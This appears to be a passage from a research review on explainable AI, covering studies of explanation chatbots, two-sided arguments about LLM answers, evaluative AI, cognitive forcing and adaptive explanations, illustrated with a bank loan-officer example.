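The engineering students wanted to know why a word counted, but they could not learn this from a fixed tutorial. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let learners ask a chatbot such questions. Their 60 participants came from fields such as psychology, chemistry and accountancy, and none had been involved in research on AI explanations.

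The researchers tested understanding by showing participants five pictures and asking, for each one, which of three image classifiers would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers were 84.1, 71.6 and 56.5 percent accurate. All three gave the same answer for each picture, so only their explanations differed. A good classifier would base its answer on several features that distinguish the animal, while a poor one might rely on the background. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

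Participants took the test twice. In between, a third of them spent 15 minutes rereading an explanation, and another third discussed it with LLaVA-1.5, a general chatbot. The rest used EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained on artificial conversations about explanations after removing answers that seemed false.

| Average share of right choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
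| Rereading | 45% | 47% |
| General chatbot | 46% | 54% |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% |

The groups improved by significantly different amounts. More time with the same explanation did almost nothing, so what helped was getting answers to questions.

Both chatbots sometimes gave false answers. Zhang and colleagues had three people check 30 answers from each chatbot. They rated 83 percent of EMCEE's answers as factually correct, compared with 72 percent of the general chatbot's. Participants asked roughly nine questions each, so a typical EMCEE user would have received one or two false answers.

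The explanation method mattered at least as much as the teaching. Before any conversation, people who saw Grad-CAM's highlights chose the right classifier 79 percent of the time. People who saw Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels, did so 21 percent of the time, worse than guessing. EMCEE raised the figure for Integrated Gradients to 44 percent, still far below what people achieved with Grad-CAM and no help. Only five people used each combination of method and chatbot, so these figures are rough, but a designer may gain more by replacing a confusing explanation than by teaching people to read it. However, the explanations that people find easiest can also be the most misleading.

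The researchers had chosen pictures for which the more accurate classifiers gave more sensible explanations, so participants could succeed by learning the simple rule that a sensible explanation means a good model. That rule fails when an AI gives a sensible explanation for a wrong answer, as it did for the doctors reading chest X-rays. People who used EMCEE also trusted the explanations more afterwards, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, but the experiment did not test whether they could recognise an explanation that deserved less trust.

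Participants also did not need specialist domain knowledge, since most people can tell whether a highlight falls on an animal or on the grass behind it. A chatbot for loan officers would also have to teach them about lending, and a false answer about lending could do more harm than one about Grad-CAM.

The second test showed that participants could use what they had learned without the chatbot, but they took it straight after the conversation. Testing was also immediate in Lai and colleagues' study of tutorials and in the online study of the Explanation Navigator, which corrected individual misreadings. All three studies found gains minutes after the help ended, but none checked whether those gains remained a week later.

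### Learning while the AI gives the answers

Tutorials and conversations take time away from work. People would lose less time if they learned from the explanations they see while making decisions. Simkute argues that they usually don't, because they can accept or skip a "shallow" explanation without thinking. Information that people never consciously rehearse is unlikely to reach long-term memory.

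People may even lose skills they already have. In a 1983 paper on automation that Simkute draws on, Bainbridge warned that people find it harder to retrieve knowledge they rarely use. A loan officer who only approves the AI's recommendations gets little practice in assessing borrowers. A trainee who starts work after the AI arrives may never learn to assess them, and so may lack the domain knowledge needed to catch the AI's mistakes.

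Researchers can't tell how well people have learned a task while the AI is helping them, because accurate advice hides a lack of skill. They have to take the AI away to find out, as Spitzer and colleagues did in their experiment on building styles. Even a correct explanation may not teach the task. The estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* did not seem to get better at pricing flats.

Contrastive explanations may teach more if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. An ordinary explanation for approving the applicant with the car loan might include only her steady income. A contrastive one could read, "You may expect a refusal because debts take up 45 percent of her income, but a third of those payments end next month." The officer learns why their usual reasoning would fail in this case.

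In the experiment described earlier, Buçinca and colleagues reported that contrastive explanations can improve people's decision skills when they anticipate people's misconceptions. But people in that experiment judged their own progress poorly, as they did in Lai and colleagues' tutorials. To measure its officers' progress, a bank would therefore have to test them on new applications without the AI.

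Simkute cites similar evidence from medical teaching without AI. Students who learned diseases by comparing them made better diagnoses than students who learned each disease separately, because the comparison drew their attention to the symptoms that distinguish one disease from another.

### Explanations that teach only some of the time

Simkute proposes that AI explanations in the workplace should help people learn. The thesis distinguishes "new" experts, who have strong technical skills but know little about the field, from "old" experts, who know the field well but have weak technical skills. At the bank, a recent data science graduate would be a new expert and the officer with twenty years of experience an old one. The graduate needs explanations that teach lending, while the officer needs ones that teach how to read the model's output.

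Simkute recommends several teaching methods besides contrast. An explanation can have the officer justify her decision before she sees the AI's reasons, or it can describe a similar past case. It can let her change the debt ratio and see how the prediction changes, which would soon show her the difference between a contribution and a slope. It can also give her feedback on her recent decisions.

All of these take effort, and Simkute acknowledges that people may resent it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, measures that made people stop and think reduced over-reliance, but participants disliked them. Simkute therefore recommends using such explanations only intermittently. Applied to the bank, the recommendations might look like this:

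| Situation | Example at the bank | Teaching explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, enough time | A large loan to a family business | Yes |
| New system or unfamiliar task | The officer's first week with the model | Yes |
| Rare or informative case | A high debt ratio that will soon fall | Yes |
| Novice who wants to learn | A trainee reviewing the day's decisions | Yes |
| Severe time pressure | A queue of applicants before closing time | No |
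| Routine or easy decision | A small loan to a long-standing customer | Only on request |

If the officer handles 40 applications a day and a teaching explanation takes three minutes, showing one for every application would take two hours, while showing one for only the four most instructive applications would take 12 minutes. Simkute also suggests that explanations should demand less of people as they learn, because experts get frustrated when a system repeats what they already know.

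Simkute derived these proposals from research in psychology and human factors, not from a trial. Separate experiments support some parts of the proposals, including contrast, feedback and prompts to stop and think. They do not show that the combination would work, that showing explanations intermittently teaches as much as showing them every time, or that people would keep their skills over months of work with an AI. A bank could find out by giving some loan officers explanations every time, others only in selected cases and others not at all. Six months later, it could test all of them, without the AI, on lending decisions and on what attributions mean.

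If the software selects which cases to use for teaching, it could miss the most instructive ones. For example, a model without data on when debts end cannot predict that an applicant's high debt ratio will soon fall. It would treat her application as a routine refusal and show no teaching explanation, even though her case is where the officer could learn most about the model's weakness. Choosing cases in which officers overrode the model, or in which a borrower's later behaviour proved it wrong, would avoid some of this problem.

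Some people may need to learn how to use an AI tool before they can learn to read its explanations. Simkute also studied scientists and software developers at a large research centre, where some scientists were stuck on how to install an AI tool or which command to type. Developers sometimes blamed the low use of their software on a lack of explainability, but the scientists, when asked, said they had not yet had a chance to think about explanations. Simkute recommends an introductory period in which experts can practise with a new system and ask its developers for help.

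## How can an interface help people weigh domain knowledge against the AI?

A loan officer may have to use the model before she has had any training. A well-designed interface can partly make up for this. It can give her reasons against the AI's answer as well as for it, hold the answer back until she has formed a view, or use examples and wording that suit what she knows. Each of these has a drawback, usually that people spend longer reading or reject some good advice.

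### Reasons for and against an answer

Language models usually explain an answer by arguing for it, so a reader with little domain knowledge sees only the case for that answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when people also see the case against it. They recruited high school graduates and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basics but could seldom solve such problems themselves. They saw answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each one they judged correctly.

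There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another also saw the "reasoning trace", the text that R1 had produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model had written these arguments afterwards.

The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It measures people's behaviour rather than their attitude towards the AI, and it differs from the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

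| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. When people saw both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. The summary also improved both results, by smaller amounts, in Palod and colleagues' figures, although they describe showing both sides as the only condition that did so.

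The differences may also be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two-sided group and the answer-only group is about five percentage points:

√(0.604 × 0.396 / 200 + 0.538 × 0.462 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The observed difference is 6.6 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person contributed eight judgements.

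Which argument works better also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the one-sided argument would have led to 71 correct judgements in 100 and the two-sided one to only 66. Making people more willing to accept answers helps when most answers are right.

For each problem, participants also said whether they knew the answer, might find it with more time, or could not solve it. The table gives the share of correct judgements, with false trust in brackets.

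| | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Argument for | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

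Arguments for and against worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem, perhaps because they knew enough to judge an objection. For people who could not solve it, the reasoning trace did slightly better on both measures. People who said they knew the answer were least accurate when they saw arguments for and against. The arguments may have led some of them to abandon a sound judgement, but the results for this group probably rest on few cases, because the researchers chose problems that participants could seldom solve.

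One of the published examples shows a weakness of the method. R1 had solved an integral correctly, but the argument against its answer was that a symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that a sign error would lead to a different option. R1 had made neither mistake. A language model told to find objections will write some for every answer, so the presence of an objection is not evidence that the answer is wrong. The loan officer can use "some of these debts may end soon" because she can look up the dates, but she can do little with "the model may have weighed the debts wrongly".

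Two-sided text is also longer. The researchers' prompt allowed 250 words for each side, so reading both would take about two minutes at 250 words a minute. An officer with 40 applications a day would need about 80 minutes to read them all, so a bank would have to shorten each side to a line or two.

### Evidence for the officer's own hypotheses

An interface that gives arguments for and against the AI's answer still starts from that answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision tools need not give an answer at all. Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against that. In a poll at one of his talks, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The poll didn't test how either approach affects people's decisions, and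 the characters' names may have influenced the vote.

Miller calls the approach *evaluative AI*. He bases it on research into expert decision makers, who use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation can fix a person's attention on one option too early. An ordinary explanation then gives the AI's reasons for advising refusal, but the officer wants to know whether the applicant will repay. With an evaluative tool, the officer could select "approve a smaller loan" and see the evidence for and against it.

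He recommends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) repeats this advice for medicine and law, and warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

A tool of this kind needs a way to score evidence for every option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the *weight of evidence*:

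weight for an outcome = log (share of cases with that outcome that have the feature / share of other cases that have it)

Suppose 40 percent of borrowers who default had a debt ratio above 40 percent, compared with 10 percent of those who repay. The weight for default is log(0.40 / 0.10), or +1.39. If 50 percent of defaulters and 80 percent of repayers have a steady income, its weight is −0.47. If 20 percent of all borrowers default, the starting odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. For a borrower with both features, the high debt ratio multiplies the odds by 4 and the steady income multiplies them by 0.625, which gives odds of 0.625 and a risk of 38 percent. Adding the weights, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds, is valid only if debt ratio and income are independent among defaulters and among repayers.

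Users apply their domain knowledge when they decide how much each weight should count. In an example from Le and colleagues, a doctor examining a skin image knows that dense hair is unrelated to cancer, so she multiplies its weight by zero. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that uses the same calculation to show evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

Le and colleagues tested the approach on house prices. Their 302 online participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and the model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but not the model's answer. For the second and third groups, over-reliance and under-reliance are measured by agreement with the model's hidden answer.

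| | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result. Someone who is 70 percent sure scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong. People scored significantly better with evidence on all three prices than with either alternative, and they took no more time, at least with three options and six features per house.

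Compared with the usual recommendation, it cut over-reliance by 20.6 points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. If those rates held elsewhere, the reduction in wrong advice followed would outweigh the increase in right advice rejected only where the model was wrong more than about 24 percent of the time:

6.6 / (6.6 + 20.6) ≈ 0.24

The true threshold is probably higher, because with three prices to choose from, a person who avoids the model's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

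Another 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence on all three prices cited the evidence more often than the other groups and relied less on their own knowledge of houses. They noticed when the evidence for two prices was about equally strong. But when the evidence favored a medium price for a house that had sold at a high price, everyone in this group chose medium. In the group that saw a recommendation, one person rejected the model's answer because the house was very old, "which is overlooked by the model".

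A design intended to put human judgement first may lead people to use less domain knowledge. All the evidence on the screen came from the model's data, so an evaluative tool for lending would have to add outside facts, such as when each debt ends.

Other tests have been less encouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants engaged little with the evidence for and against each option.

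De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, tested whether expertise changes the result. They had 11 doctors and 10 medical students diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children, using one interface that recommended a single option and another that let them test several. Some cases came with an inappropriate treatment suggestion. The interface's effect did not differ significantly between doctors and students on any measure, but with groups this small, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. According to the text, students handled inappropriate suggestions worse with the less automated interface, but according to the note to the results table, the figures mean the opposite, so the question remains open.

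### Examples that show what is typical

Evidence for and against a price helps someone who knows roughly what houses cost. A person who has never seen the domain before may need to learn what a normal case looks like. In the earlier experiment with digits in the Kannada script, people missed many of the network's errors although they saw the three training images most similar to each digit. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried choosing those images differently. Their method has six steps:

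1. Take 1,000 training images of each numeral and find the regions that most affect the network's prediction, using LIME, a method that alters parts of an image and records what changes.
2. Keep the regions that recur across many images of the same numeral.
3. Drop those that contribute little to predictions overall, as measured by another method, SAGE.
4. Group regions of similar shape and keep one from each of seven groups, removing any that largely overlap.
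5. Build a prototype of the numeral by taking the median value of each pixel across all its training images.
6. Show the three training images of the predicted numeral that differ least from the prototype inside the chosen regions.

The last step adds up the squared differences between the prototype's pixel values and those of each candidate image. If a region has three pixels with prototype values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and a candidate has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, that region adds 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05 to the candidate's score. The interface shows the images with the lowest totals. If the network misclassifies a digit, the user sees three clear examples of the numeral it predicted and can notice that the new digit doesn't match.

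Ford and Keane tested this with 98 people who judged 36 digits, half of them misread by the network.

| | Most similar images | Feature-guided images |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

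People doubted the AI's wrong answers more, but not its right ones, and they worked faster. Their trust in the system and their ratings of how helpful the examples were did not change significantly. The improvement is modest, since wrong answers still received an average rating of 2.49, close to the middle of the scale. The computer does the extra work instead of the user, because trying 500 altered versions of each image takes 500,000 predictions per numeral before anyone sees an example.

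Compared with the most similar images, the new examples were further from the digit in question and closer to the prototype. They therefore show less about which cases the network found similar and more about how people normally write the numeral. This makes them more like a domain explanation than a model explanation, which may be why they helped people without the relevant knowledge.

The method suits categories with a typical appearance. Borrowers default for different reasons, such as heavy debts, illness or a lost job, so an "average defaulter" might not resemble any real one. The researchers tested the method only on clean, centred digits, so whether it would work in medicine or lending is still unknown.

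### Deciding before the advice appears

Designers can also change when people see the AI's advice, without changing the explanation. *Cognitive forcing* means making people think about a case before they can follow the AI. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions, in which participants had to request the AI's recommendation, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. People who decide first can compare their answer with the AI's. Deciding first would also give the loan officer a reason to look for the end dates of the debts before the AI's recommendation to refuse the application influenced her.

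According to Miller, these unpopular measures reduced over-reliance only slightly, and task performance did not differ significantly. Other researchers later added a fourth version, which shows the AI's explanation but hides its answer.

Le and colleagues included this fourth version in their housing experiment, where forcing did not reduce reliance errors overall. Hiding the answer lowered over-reliance by about 20 points but raised under-reliance by 23. Across the 12 houses, people followed wrong advice or departed from right advice 5.5 times on average with the recommendation and 5.7 times without it. Many ignored the evidence because they could not tell which price it supported.

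Later work on language models found a similar pattern. Palod and colleagues report that Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several measures against over-reliance on a language model's advice, and that these reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. Experts can also rely too little on AI. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own assessment first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

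Miller also cites a study of gastroenterologists in which intuitive diagnosis was more accurate than working through hypotheses step by step. Forcing an experienced officer to pause and justify everything could therefore interfere with judgements she makes well.

A 30-second wait on each of 40 applications a day adds 20 minutes, and a full first decision would take longer. As with teaching explanations, a bank could use the pause only on selected applications, such as large loans.

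### Text that adapts to the reader

Software could also adjust an explanation to what each reader knows. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) built a program that estimates how much a user knows about each question from its wording and how they type it, then adjusts the answer. For every word, the program calculates 12 numbers, including how long the user holds each key down, how much the timing varies and how often they press backspace.

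The language model GPT-4.1 receives this information and ten of the user's earlier questions, each labelled with the user's own rating of their expertise. It then picks a level from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). A second set of instructions sets how much detail and technical vocabulary a language model should use at that level.

Forty participants from chemistry, computer science and business typed 1,270 questions. The program's estimate differed from the user's self-rating by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. The earlier method is a weak baseline, because about half the questions came from people who rated themselves novices, and a program that always answered "novice" would have had an average error of 0.95. Using only the wording of the questions reduced the error to 0.49, and adding keystrokes reduced it to 0.40.

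Participants' satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the answers matched their self-reported level. In a follow-up, 16 of them rated answers to their earlier questions. Average satisfaction was 3.59 when the answers weren't adapted, 4.01 when they were adapted to the self-reported level and 3.98 when they were adapted to the program's estimate of that level. These ratings don't show that anyone learned more or made better decisions.

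They also don't show what effect a wrong estimate of expertise has. In the study, an expert in computer science asked the chatbot for "everything" about two scheduling methods, and the version of the program that used only wording classed the expert as a novice. A beginner in chemistry typed smoothly, and the version that used only keystrokes classed the beginner as proficient. The full program classed both people correctly.

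In lending, an expert who gets the novice text would probably waste time and might skip the one line she needed. A novice who gets the expert text may see "debt ratio high, adjust for expiring debts" and not know what to adjust. If the text leaves out an exception because experts are assumed to know it, she may never learn that it exists. Giving a novice the expert text seems more dangerous, because she would see no sign that something was missing.

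The program learns from self-ratings, so even a perfect estimate could mislead. Someone who overrates her knowledge of lending will get text written for an expert. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that typing also reflects tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. Recording bank officers' keystrokes would also create a privacy problem. Letting officers choose between short and full text avoids most of these problems, although they can still choose badly.

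### Redesigning the loan screen

The officer's current screen shows the note about heavy debts next to "debt ratio +0.09", so the note looks like the model's reason. The bank could improve the screen in five steps.

The interface should start by putting the contributions under the heading "What moved the prediction" and the note under "What lenders know". None of the studies above tested these labels. Using separate headings is also an inference, because Dikmen's investing study was too small to settle whether domain knowledge works better on a separate display or inside the assistant. The experiment with the Explanation Navigator supports adding a line on scope, such as "These numbers do not show what would happen if her debts changed."

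The note should also give its source and main exceptions: "Bank lending manual, reviewed March 2026. Exceptions include debts that end soon and large savings. There may be others." Palod and colleagues report that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), sources reduced people's reliance on a language model's wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. This gives some support for showing a source, but the recommendation to list exceptions is an inference.

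The third step is to flag conflict. The program checks the credit report for debts that end within three months, lowers the debt ratio accordingly and runs the model again. If the advice changes, the screen gives a reason on each side:

| For approval | For refusal |
|---|---|
| $900 of her $2,700 monthly debt payments ends next month. The model does not use end dates. With the lower payments, it would predict a risk of 0.25, below the bank's limit of 0.30. | Her credit history is still short, which adds 0.07 to the predicted risk. |

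Both entries contain facts the officer can check, unlike the objections to the integral. The two-sided layout has only weak experimental support. In the earlier arithmetic, the model was usually right when it disagreed with the lending rule, so the bank should flag only the kinds of cases where the rule has done better than the model on the bank's past loans.

For large loans, the screen could also ask for the officer's own decision before it shows the advice. Experiments suggest that this would reduce over-reliance but also lead her to reject more good advice, so the bank would have to measure both effects.

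Finally, the interface can put everything else behind a button: the manual's full text, the list of debts, and an account of how the contributions add up. This keeps the screen short, but officers won't always press the button. Chan's participants undervalued explanations that would have complemented what they privately knew. The conflict and the exceptions should therefore stay visible, even in the short version of the text.

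| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Label statements about the model and about lending | Inference |
| State what the contributions cannot show | Experiment with 316 people, tested immediately afterwards |
| Give a source for the note | Experiment on general-knowledge questions, not lending |
| List the main exceptions | Inference |
| Give a reason on each side of a conflict | Experiments on exam problems and house prices, with mixed results |
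| Flag only known weak cases | Inference from the arithmetic of disagreement |
| Ask for a first decision on large loans | Experiments: less over-reliance, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Offer further detail on request | Inference |

For an applicant whose debts run for another five years, the program would flag nothing. The officer would see the advice, the three contributions and the note with its exceptions. If the applicant had large savings, the officer would have to spot that exception herself.
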